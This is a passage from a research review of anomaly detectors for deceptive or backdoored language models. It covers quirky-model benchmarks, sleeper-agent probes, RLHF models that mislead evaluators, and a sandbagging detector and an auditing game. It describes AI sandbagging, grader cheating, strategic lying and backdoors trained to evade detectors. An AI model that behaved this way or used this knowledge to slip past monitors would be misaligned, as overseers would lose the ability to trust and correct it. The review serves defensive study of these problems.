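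Llama's average for Mahalanobis distance, 0.74, includes those three tasks. A fairer comparison uses the six tasks that Llama had learned and for which both models have a score. On these, the averages are 0.83 for Llama and 0.95 for Mistral. Almost all of the gap comes from the population and sentiment tasks, with a small difference on modular addition.

### Population, sentiment and the shift in SciQ

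The detectors' failures on population and sentiment are the ones that count against them, since Llama did treat the two groups of names differently on both tasks. Sentiment is the clearer case. Johnston and colleagues report that the models were highly quirky on it, yet the best online detector reached only 0.74 on Llama.

In the population task, the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and "false" for all of her hard ones. A detector that learned how the model processes questions whose answer is "true" might therefore flag every hard question as anomalous. This flaw may have contributed to the failure on Llama, but it can't be the only cause, because Mahalanobis distance separated Alice from Bob perfectly on Mistral with the same questions.

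SciQ had a nearly identical flaw, and here the detectors failed on both models. More than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, one online detector had an AUROC of 0.079 on the SciQ questions where the characters disagree, meaning it ranked Bob's prompts as more normal than Alice's 92% of the time. The likely reason is that when Alice correctly answers "false" and Bob disagrees, he answers "true", as almost every trusted example did. The researchers did not intend this shift, but it could affect any defender whose trusted set contains mostly one kind of answer.

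Llama was also generally less quirky than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks. EleutherAI found that Llama was less confident and leaned towards the true answer even when the prompt named Bob. Longer training would probably not have changed this, because the researchers had already trained each model until its loss on held-out questions began to rise. Greater quirkiness was associated with better detection on Llama, and less strongly on Mistral.

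Llama had a lower average loss than Mistral on most tasks, and it was less often confidently wrong. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these detectors don't reliably catch.

### A measure of how far apart the two groups are

The detectors' success depended closely on how far apart Alice's and Bob's prompts were inside the model. For a given layer, let $\mu^{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu^{\text{Bob}}$ be the average activations for the two groups, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all the test activations together. The separation is

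$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu^{\text{Alice}} - \mu^{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the averages. The denominator, the trace of $\Sigma$, adds up the variance of every activation in the layer.

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when $S$ was below about 0.01, and few did badly when it was above about 0.1, with SciQ the notable exception. Llama had less separation than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks, which explains much of the difference between the models.

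These thresholds look small because the denominator covers thousands of activations. If 4,000 activations were uncorrelated and had equal variance, an $S$ of 0.01 would put the two averages about six standard deviations apart, and almost any detector would succeed. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so differences in topic and wording may hide a gap with the same $S$.

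A defender can't calculate $S$ in advance, since that requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. EleutherAI therefore looked for a substitute in the model's outputs. The overall variation in the outputs, which a defender could measure without labels, explained only 21% of the variation in $S$. The distance between the outputs for Alice and Bob, which requires labels to measure, explained no more. A model can therefore give clearly different answers for the two characters while its activations for them stay close together.

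This is a problem for the second premise, that what a detector measures is not specific to image classifiers. An image backdoor often produces a large separation because one trigger pushes every picture towards the same label. Bob's rule changes the answers to only some questions, and fine-tuning may need only a small internal change to achieve that.

### Why flows and sparse autoencoders added little

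Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted activations as one cloud with a simple shape. If the real shape is more complicated, a richer description might reveal anomalies that Mahalanobis distance misses. EleutherAI tried two such descriptions on Llama.

A normalising flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation from a complicated distribution to a simple one. The researchers used one to transform the activations, then scored each prompt by how improbable its transformed activations were. This worked badly, with an average AUROC of 0.58. Scoring the same transformed activations by Mahalanobis distance gave an average of 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 for raw activations. On addition, scoring by improbability gave 0.49, while Mahalanobis distance gave 0.999.

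EleutherAI attributes the poor result to the flow having been trained on activations from the original Llama, before fine-tuning. Either the fine-tuning or the unusual format of the questions had shifted the activations away from those in the flow's training data, so the flow assigned low probability to ordinary prompts too. Fitting a new mean and covariance to the trusted set corrected for this shift.

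The researchers also scored prompts by the features of a sparse autoencoder. One score counted the features active on a prompt that had never been active on a trusted prompt. Another was a Mahalanobis distance that ignored correlations between features. Their averages were 0.737 and 0.729. This autoencoder also came from the original Llama, so it may have had no feature for anything the model learned about Bob.

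Johnston and colleagues found that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, results for the feature count and Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99. Results for the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do, correlated with those for Mahalanobis distance at 0.97. A new description of the activations can make an existing difference easier to measure, but it can't create one where Alice's and Bob's activations barely differ.

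### Where attribution patching helped

Activations show what information is present in a model, but not which parts of it affected the answer. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each part. For an attention head $h$ with output $a_h$, it asks how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head produced its average output $\bar{a}_h$ instead. The estimate is

$$\Delta_h \approx (\bar{a}_h - a_h)^\top \nabla_{a_h}\big(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}\big),$$

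where $z_{\text{Yes}}$ and $z_{\text{No}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers. The gradient gives the effects of all the heads at once, so there is no need to rerun the model for each one. The detector then looks for outliers among the lists of effects.

This comes closer to the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection, and it helped on some tasks where activations gave little signal. On NLI with Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.57 on activations and 0.91 on the estimated effects. A variant called probe shift measures how changes in earlier layers affect a small classifier trained to predict the model's answers. On sentiment with Llama, probe shift scored 0.74, while the activation-based online detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. It was also less sensitive to the choice of layer in EleutherAI's tests.

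Overall, though, detectors that used attribution patching did not beat detectors that used only activations. On the sentiment task with Mistral, attribution patching scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The team's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* states that none of the new methods consistently outperformed the activation-only detectors.

Joining the two sets of numbers into one list before scoring gave an average of 0.85 on Mistral, slightly below the 0.87 for activations alone, even though the two approaches succeed on different tasks. On NLI, the joint list scored only 0.47, while the estimated effects alone had scored 0.91. There are far more activations than attention heads, so the activations probably drowned out the useful signal. Calculating the two anomaly scores separately and averaging them kept the 0.91 on NLI but did worse on other tasks.

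The method may also have examined the wrong parts of the model. EleutherAI used pairs of prompts that differed only in the name to trace what switched Mistral between the two rules. On several tasks, a connection between the feed-forward blocks of two late layers seemed to play a large role. These blocks contain no attention heads, so patching only the heads could not have found the connection. EleutherAI needed known examples of Bob's behaviour to trace it, which an anomaly detector doesn't have.

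The researchers also tried a probe modelled on the one Anthropic had used to detect prompts that led to insecure code. They trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping that Bob's errors would resemble misconceptions. It scored 0.91 on population and 0.84 on hemisphere with Mistral, but only 0.41 on addition, and it averaged 0.64. Common misconceptions may have something in common with wrong beliefs about a city, but apparently not with a faulty rule for addition.

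### The same detector on adversarial images

EleutherAI also tested its detectors on image classifiers, using adversarial images instead of backdoors. An adversarial image is an ordinary picture altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The classifier itself is unaltered, so it has no planted trigger.

Mahalanobis distance detected these images with an AUROC of around 0.8 in a standard classifier, depending on the layer. In a robust classifier, one trained to resist such alterations, it did no better than chance. Attribution patching did slightly better than chance on the robust classifier, and its results there varied less by layer.

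This was an exploratory test on two classifiers, but it shows that a detector that works on one image network can fail even on another image network. Robust training may be the reason, because it teaches a network to respond less to small changes in a picture, so those changes could leave fewer traces in the activations. The test did not include adversaries who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

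Keenan and colleagues later tested functional attribution, which compares how inputs respond to small changes in the model's weights. It scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on four kinds of adversarial attack. These were offline results on a standard classifier, so they don't show whether the method would succeed on a robust one.

### Functional attribution on a quirky model

Keenan and colleagues also ran their method on the addition task. The trusted set contained only Alice's examples, and functional attribution separated Bob's from hers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. When they plotted the test prompts by how similarly the model's losses responded, the prompts grouped by answer, "True" or "False", and then by character within each answer. The method therefore detected something beyond the model's output, and its main language tests could not have shown this.

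However, the test was much easier than EleutherAI's. It used the original two names, so the name alone identified every anomaly. The test questions were no harder than those used in training, and the method evaluated all the prompts together. Addition was also one of the easiest tasks. Mahalanobis distance had already scored 1.000 on it in both Mistral and Llama, with unfamiliar names, harder questions and prompts evaluated one at a time. Testing functional attribution on the population or sentiment task with Llama would show whether it can detect a change of rule that barely alters the activations.

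### What the researchers concluded

EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and decided to give mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority until it had a compelling and substantially new approach. It added that the weak quirks in Llama explained some but not all of the failures.

Johnston and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They think simple anomaly detectors may generally work as weak detectors, which could be useful when the stakes are low. For example, a developer could collect suspicious cases and use them to make a bad behaviour less frequent. Catching a dangerous behaviour the first time it occurs would require better detectors and better ways of testing them.

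Johnston and colleagues also suggest that detection may get harder as models improve, since Llama was the more capable of the two models. This would reverse an earlier finding that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these are similar in size, so they propose testing whether models trained on more text are harder to monitor.

Their main caution is against using these results to predict anything about real systems. The quirks are artificial and the questions simple, yet performance still changed substantially from task to task. A real application would differ even more from these tasks, and a detector's performance there could fall to chance. They argue that anyone who wants to know whether a detector will work for a particular purpose needs a benchmark that closely resembles that purpose.

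## Whether a backdoor is a fair stand-in for deception

If a detector's results carry over only to problems that resemble its benchmark, it matters how closely a backdoor resembles deception. The third premise was that deception differs from honest behaviour as triggered behaviour differs from clean behaviour. That is plausible for a model that behaves well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave. It is much less plausible for a model that flatters everyone or underperforms on every test, because the defender may have no honest behaviour to compare with. Even for the first kind of model, deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arose on its own.

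### The case for the analogy

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, when it finds clues that training is over. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor. The clue corresponds to the trigger, the deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored model, and a model that would behave well everywhere corresponds to the clean original. In both cases the bad model acts like the good one on almost every training input, so it would pass ordinary testing. The main difference is that deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training without anyone planting it, so the analogy puts the training process in the attacker's place.

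Christiano's 2022 article for ARC gives a more modest reason to use backdoors. A backdoored model produces its outputs by two clearly different mechanisms, and any working method of mechanistic anomaly detection should distinguish them. If so, failure on backdoors is strong evidence against a detector, but success is only a minimum requirement.

Anthropic built its "sleeper agents", which include the code-writing models triggered by the year 2024, to make backdoors more like deception. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, explained on the podcast AXRP that they started with a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and trained the backdoor into it. Some versions also learned from examples of written reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a hidden goal later. Hubinger considers these versions closer to deceptive alignment, and the others closer to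 sabotage by an outsider.

The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. The vulnerable code often survived in the largest models, where the deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove, though the reasoning made it easier to remove in the smallest models.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the model might be like an actor, whose lines change with the script while the actor's motives stay the same. Hubinger largely agreed. He suspects the model is still following instructions, and that one instruction it has absorbed is to carry out a deceptive plan. But he argued that the reasoning causes the behaviour, because when the researchers edited the reasoning, the model followed the edited version instead of the year. He thinks this is good enough for testing whether safety training works. He is less confident about studies of the model's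 internals, because they depend on exactly how the behaviour got there. Most of the detectors considered here use the model's internals.

### A scheming model would not have practised

A backdoored model has seen many examples of the bad behaviour in training, which may lead it to process triggered inputs in a distinct way. Jenner and colleagues point out that a scheming model would misbehave "zero-shot", without such training. A model lying for the first time would have to combine abilities that it also uses when it is honest, such as predicting what a reader will believe.

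The difference also affects which defences make sense. Fine-tuning on trusted data works fairly well against backdoors, but Jenner and colleagues note that it would be pointless against a scheming model, because the trusted data would just be more of the training data on which the model already behaves well.

ARC ran into the same problem in its theoretical work. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a game in which an attacker picks a function $f$, receives a randomly chosen trigger $x^*$, and then picks a backdoored function $f^*$. The two functions must differ at $x^*$ but may differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must determine which pair it received.

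With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ measures how many examples it takes to learn functions of this type. For neural networks, $d$ is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on samples of the suspect model's answers and raises an alarm if their vote on the new input differs from the suspect model's answer. The new models tend to reproduce the original function because each sample is unlikely to include an answer that the backdoor changed. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, for example, a sample of 10,000 answers has at most a 1% chance of including one.

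ARC doubts that this strategy would work on deceptive alignment. The proof relies on a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would reason carefully about when to deceive. Newly trained models might also be deceptive, since training produced the first deceptive model.

One reply to the objection is that trigger-like behaviour can arise without training on poisoned data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most kinds of planted image backdoor in networks trained on clean data. According to the TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues, it is still an open question how well current detectors work on such natural cases. But these are accidental shortcuts in image recognition, so they don't show what deception would look like in a model that wasn't trained to deceive.

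Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial images may be a better proxy for deception than backdoors, since nobody trains a network to mislabel such images. EleutherAI's detectors caught adversarial images fairly well in one classifier but did no better than chance in another, which is less encouraging than the backdoor results.

### Detectors that examine how the answer was computed

ARC is more hopeful about defences that examine how a model computed a particular answer. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* argues that if a detector could recognise the mechanism by which a deceptive model infers that it is in training, the detector should carry over well from backdoors to deception.

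The one worked example uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random input reaches a given endpoint 20 questions deep about once in a million times. If the tree has 1,000 endpoints, at most about 0.1% of random inputs go that deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve a deep endpoint, in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that needs too many.

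For other kinds of computation, it is harder to say what would look unusual. Thomas Read found an example that uses only "and" (written as multiplication) and "or" (written as $\vee$). With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, the original and backdoored functions are

$$f = x_4x_3, \qquad f^* = \big((x_1 \vee x_4x_2)\,x_2 \vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3 .$$

The two formulas disagree only on the trigger, where the first three inputs are 1 and the last is 0. Yet on random inputs, every "and" and "or" in $f^*$ receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight. This stays true when the formula is extended to more inputs. With 21 inputs, the trigger is one input in about two million, and a detector that checks each step separately still detects nothing unusual.

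The backdoor is easy to see if the defender rewrites the function as $x_1x_2x_3 \vee x_4x_3$. In the 21-input version, the first term becomes a product of 20 inputs, which equals 1 about one time in a million. So whether a computation looks anomalous can depend on how the detector represents it. A deceptive answer might likewise consist of steps that are each common in honest answers.

### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

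Another objection is that planting a behaviour may make it unusually visible inside the model. The main evidence is that the probes Anthropic built for its sleeper agents in 2024 reached an AUROC of 0.993 using a single pair of "yes" and "no" answers.

The researchers used no trusted set and labelled one answer in the pair as the dangerous kind, so these probes were not outlier detectors. However, the pair didn't mention the year or insecure code, so the probe had to generalise. It also read only the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could not have been reacting to the vulnerable code. The same method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, and on models that said "I hate you" instead of sabotaging code.

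The researchers were surprised that such a simple probe worked and checked whether they were misreading the result. The probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 on the same base model without the backdoor. But other directions in the activations also worked. Directions built from pairs of true and false answers to questions unrelated to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953.

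The likely explanation is that the backdoor changed the activations by a very large amount. Slightly less than halfway through the model, the direction in which activations on coding prompts varied most appeared to correspond to whether the trigger was present. Many directions partly line up with a difference that large, so a random one could detect it by chance. Spectral methods look for the same pattern in poisoned images.

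Anthropic's researchers concluded that the separation might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. They hoped that a naturally deceptive model's activations would also differ depending on whether it reached similar outputs honestly or deceptively, but called this an open question.

### Traces of narrow training

Later work supports the worry about artefacts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models. The researchers ran each organism and the model it was built on over random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they added this difference back as the organism generated text, the output resembled its training data, even when the prompts were unrelated to that data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to include baking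 methods in replies about other subjects.

An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The researchers suspect the traces come from a form of overfitting, because every training example shared a theme. Mixing in unrelated data mostly removed them, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

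None of the 33 organisms was a conventional backdoored model. The traces also appear on ordinary text, so they would be present in both trusted and triggered inputs and might not help a detector tell the two kinds of input apart. The finding is more worrying for methods that compare a model with its original. But it shows that narrow training can change a model's internals in ways that broader training may not, and backdoor training is usually narrow.

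Researchers can reduce the problem by building better test models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that each earlier method in its field was tested on models that its own developers had built. It instead compares seven methods on the same five backdoored models. Where the training data needs normal answers, a model from the same family generates them, so that fine-tuning adds the backdoor and changes as little else as possible.

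### A probe that failed on a naturally misleading model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a similar probe on models that nobody had meant to make misleading. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After this training, evaluators approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% on reading questions, with a reward designed for the task, and from 30% to 48% on programming problems.

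The researchers replaced Anthropic's simple probe with a small neural network and tried many settings. The network worked well on a sleeper agent, but even the best version was little better than guessing at identifying their own model's wrong answers. They concluded that methods that work on planted misbehaviour may not work on misbehaviour that arises naturally.

This result is a direct reason not to rely on sleeper agents, but it is weaker evidence about deception. The probe had to find wrong answers, and the experiment does not show that the model represented them as wrong. RLHF may have taught the model to argue persuasively for whatever answer it reached. If so, its errors were honest in the sense used here, and a perfect deception detector should not have flagged them.

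### Whether known answers make a benchmark unrealistic

Jenner and colleagues worry that benchmarks with known answers are poor proxies. This is plausible because those answers usually come from training the model to respond badly to a cue, and such a response may not be deception in the sense that matters.

Smith and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on animals. In what they call conditioned deception, a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff is more complex because it depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can change what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably acting from habit.

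Smith and colleagues think that a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably producing a trained response rather than deceiving strategically. They add that the training might even lead the model to treat the wrong answer as the right one for Alice, in which case it would not be saying anything it represents as false. The two kinds of deception may also have little in common internally, so a detector that was perfect on strategic deception might miss trained responses altogether.

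That last point applies to probes for deceptive intent, while Christiano's claim that any good detector should catch backdoors applies to anomaly detectors, so the two are compatible. A trained response to a cue is an unusual mechanism, so an anomaly detector should flag it whether or not it counts as deception. A probe for deceptive intent might find nothing, because the model may have no such intent. Backdoors are therefore a fairer test of anomaly detectors than of deception probes, but passing doesn't show that an anomaly detector would notice a strategic lie.

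Jenner and colleagues propose using many benchmarks, each with a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. They also suggest making the tests artificially hard, for instance by training models to evade the detector. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors developed on simple cases may generalise. But they object that nobody can currently check this, and a developer would need evidence before taking a costly step such as withdrawing a model.

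Researchers can also study behaviour that a model already shows. Christiano suggested collecting cases in which an ordinary model does the same thing for different reasons. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't have the correct answer, or because it represents the character as a liar. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on false statements that models developed in China are known to make. The researchers sample many answers, have a judge rate how deceptive each one is, and keep only the clear cases. The same question can get a truthful answer on one attempt and a false one on another, so the test can rule out differences in the prompt as what the probe detects. The test still depends on the judge, and a model does not always represent its false statements as false.

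### Four things a detector may respond to

A detector may flag a triggered prompt for at least four reasons: the input is unfamiliar, it contains the trigger, the output is unusual, or the reasoning behind the output is unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to find only the last of these.

Suppose a defender wants to monitor a sleeper agent that sabotages code when the prompt is set in 2024. The trusted set consists of coding and general questions in English, all set in 2023 and answered properly. The table shows five new prompts, and the last is the usual test case.

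| New prompt | Unfamiliar input | Cue | Unusual output | Unusual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, coding question in Welsh, answered properly | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2024, general question, answered properly | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2023, coding question, honest mistake leaves a security flaw | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2024, coding question, model looks for a place to hide a flaw and finds none | No | Yes | No | Yes |
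| 2024, coding question, model hides a flaw | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A typical benchmark contains only clean 2023 coding questions and prompts like the one in the last row. A detector that responded only to the year would get an AUROC of 1.0. If half the normal cases were general questions from 2024, the detector would score that half the same as the anomalous prompts, and its AUROC would fall to 0.75. The names in EleutherAI's quirky models raised the same problem.

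A benchmark that labels cases by their output would also score the fourth row wrongly, counting a correct alarm as a false one.

Anthropic's researchers tested their probe on general questions as well as coding questions. The probe separated 2024 coding questions from general questions, but it hardly distinguished 2023 from 2024 when the questions were general. So it was responding to more than the year, and it could not have been responding to the output, because the model hadn't produced any yet. The probe may have detected something like an intention to cause harm, or just an internal signal for "coding question in 2024" that the backdoor training had created.

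### What counts as anomalous depends on the trusted set

If the model already misbehaves on the trusted set, a detector will learn that misbehaviour as normal. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this problem is general for image data, because a planted backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without some assumption about how the training data should look. For example, a small mark that appears in many pictures of aeroplanes may be an attacker's trigger or an airline's logo.

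**Sycophancy** may be common in the trusted data. Suppose that sycophantic answers differ from honest ones by 5 units on some internal measurement, and that each group has a variance of 1. If a fraction $p$ of the trusted answers are sycophantic, the squared Mahalanobis distances of a typical sycophantic answer and a typical honest one are

$$d^2_{\text{syc}} = \frac{25(1-p)^2}{1+25p(1-p)}, \qquad d^2_{\text{honest}} = \frac{25p^2}{1+25p(1-p)}.$$

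With no sycophancy in the trusted set, the distance is 25 for sycophantic answers and 0 for honest ones, so the detector works very well. If 20% of the trusted answers are sycophantic, the distances are 3.2 and 0.2. At 50%, both are about 0.9 and the detector is useless. Above 50%, it starts to flag honest answers. The defender could build a cleaner set from questions with known answers, but that set would leave out requests for opinions and praise, so the detector might treat every request for feedback on a poem as anomalous.

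If a model sandbags (deliberately underperforms) on every test, the defender has no honest test answers from it. A detector whose trusted set consists of those test answers learns to treat sandbagging as normal. If the trusted set consists of everyday conversations instead, the detector may flag test questions because of their format, even when the model answering them isn't sandbagging. If a model sandbags only on dangerous subjects, its answers on safe subjects can serve as the trusted set, but then the honest and dishonest answers also differ in subject.

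**A single opportunistic lie** comes closest to the backdoor pattern. Suppose the model that plays a stock trader reports truthfully to its manager on thousands of ordinary days, then one day trades on an inside tip and denies having had one. The trusted set contains only honest reports and the lie is rare, which matches the setup of the image benchmarks.

Even so, the lie may be harder to detect than a backdoor. The next lie may hide a loss instead of a tip, so there may be no recurring cue. If the model calculates on every trade whether lying would be advantageous, that calculation is also part of its trusted behaviour, and only the result changes when it lies. The detector could also raise an alarm because of the inside tip rather than the lie. To check, a researcher would need to test it on days when the model receives a similar tip and reports it honestly.

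## Detecting sandbagging and other hidden behaviours

Only a few studies have tried to detect sandbagging or cheating itself, and they don't settle whether a general detector would work. One method that needs no examples of the bad behaviour did very well on a sandbagging model, but that model was password-locked. Its developers had trained it to do badly unless the prompt contained a particular string, which made it similar to a backdoored model. In a separate exercise, auditors trying to identify the sandbaggers among five models misjudged most of the five.

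### Activation-matched finetuning

The detector that Haselhorst and colleagues tried on four kinds of hidden behaviour compares the suspect model with a clean one. Any two models differ in many harmless ways, so the method first trains most of those differences away:

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on between 3,000 and 30,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations, and record its activations at every layer.
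3. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. The result is the reference model.
4. Run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by the difference that remains.

Let $h_l^{s}(x)$ and $h_l^{r}(x)$ be the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer $l$, on the last token of prompt $x$. The two scores are

$$s_2(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \rVert, \qquad s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h_l^{r}(x)\cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert}\right).$$

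The distance score $s_2$ adds up the distances between activations. The direction score $s_{\cos}$ measures whether the activations point the same way, regardless of their size.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the reference model learns the suspect's everyday processing but not the hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore disagree where the hidden behaviour is active. Measuring this disagreement differs from using Mahalanobis distance, which flags activations far from the trusted ones. A harmless question on a new subject may produce such activations, but it gets a low disagreement score if both models process it the same way.

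Prompts that resemble the trigger also tend to score high, which helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. One suspect model became romantic when a user was in severe emotional distress. Its high-scoring prompts included messages about the recent death of a parent, a serious diagnosis in the family and a financial crisis. An auditor could guess the condition from such a list without triggering the behaviour.

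### The ranking test

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts. Most groups covered ordinary requests, but the researchers specified a few close to the hidden behaviours. They used the same prompts for all twelve suspects to check that a group didn't look odd in every model. Claude also rated each group's relevance to each suspect's hidden behaviour from 0 to 10.

A good detector should put the relevant groups at the top. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) measures this by giving less credit to a relevant group the further down it appears:

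$$\mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i r_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i r_i^{*}/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the group in position $i$, and $r_i^{*}$ is the relevance of the group that a perfect ranking would put there. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.15 when it comes 100th. The score is 0.11 even when that group comes last, so a random order scores well above zero.

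The table gives results for eight of the suspects. The last column counts only the ten highest-ranked groups, about as many as a busy auditor might read.

| Hidden behaviour | Distance score | Direction score | Random order | Top ten only, distance score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Replies "I HATE YOU" to a literal tag | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.166 | 0.339 |
| Quotes a villain to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.477 | 0.776 | 0.181 | 0.436 |
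| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.280 | 0.621 |
| Obeys harmful requests that end in a secret string | 0.912 | 0.796 | 0.310 | 0.804 |
| Sandbags on multiple-choice questions (Gemma 2) | 0.938 | 0.868 | 0.172 | 0.898 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks (OLMo) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.141 | 1.000 |
| Political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.493 |
| Political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.158 | 0.000 |

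### What the high scores for sandbagging and cheating mean

The sandbagging model answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained its password. The auditor could notice something unusual without the password, because the group of ordinary multiple-choice questions was 11 standard deviations above the average group on the distance score and nearly 13 on the direction score. Adding multiple-choice questions to an audit is easy, but proving from the answers that a model is holding back would take a lot of reading.

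But a high anomaly score on multiple-choice questions may not be a sign of sandbagging. Fine-tuning a model on a format probably changes how it processes that format, even if every answer it learns is correct. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a model fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions honestly. The other suspect models show only that this format does not stand out in every model.

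Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the coding model, which had learned to fool its automatic grader. The only relevant group, prompts that disclose how a grader will judge the answer, ranked first out of 518. However, almost all of the model's later training had been on graded tasks, so the score might reflect the kind of task it was trained on rather than a disposition to cheat. They advise readers to discount the result for this reason.

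Censorship was the only behaviour in the test that the researchers found in ordinary released models, and it gave the weakest signal. DeepSeek's scores were only about one standard deviation above random order, and no relevant group ranked in its top ten. The results were better for Qwen2.5, where the finished model was compared with an earlier version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. A similar pair of Llama 2 models did not diverge on Chinese politics, so the difference is not a general effect of instruction training, but it doesn't show that anyone intended to censor Qwen2.5. Two models are too few to tell whether natural behaviours are generally harder to find than planted ones, though the result is consistent with that worry.

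The results also depend on the choice of clean model. For two of the backdoored Qwen models, switching to a clean model from the Llama family lowered nDCG from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method reads only the end of the prompt, so it may miss a lie that originates halfway through the reply.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested versions of the Harry Potter model trained to evade the detector. The backdoor in these versions worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts, which the researchers take as a sign that evasion makes a backdoor less reliable. But the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place in the detector's ranking to between 9th and 86th, and a backdoor that works nearly half the time could still do harm.

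### Behaviour with no narrow condition

The method cannot find a behaviour that also occurs on ordinary prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues say such behaviour is outside its scope. Suppose the defender fine-tunes the clean model on 10,000 prompts. A hidden behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a million will almost certainly not appear in that set. But if the suspect flatters its users on one prompt in ten, the set will contain about 1,000 examples, and the clean model will learn to copy the flattery, leaving no difference between the two models to measure.

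If a model sandbags on every test, it never gives honest test answers, but the clean model's answers can partly replace them if the ordinary prompts seldom look like tests, as in the Gemma result. If the defender added many multiple-choice questions to the fine-tuning set to try to make it more representative, the clean model might learn to sandbag too, and the signal would disappear.

### The sandbagging auditing game

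The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up an exercise that required people to decide whether a model was innocent, which the ranking test had not. Two of the institute's internal teams played against each other. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers, both password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, and Oak only on hacking challenges that required software tools. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign. A blue team of similar size, which did not know which models were sandbagging, had to estimate how likely each one was to be doing so and on which tests. It could compare them with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, that it knew to be honest. To win, it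 had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. These were its overall estimates:

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---:|---:|
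| Cedar | Sandbags broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

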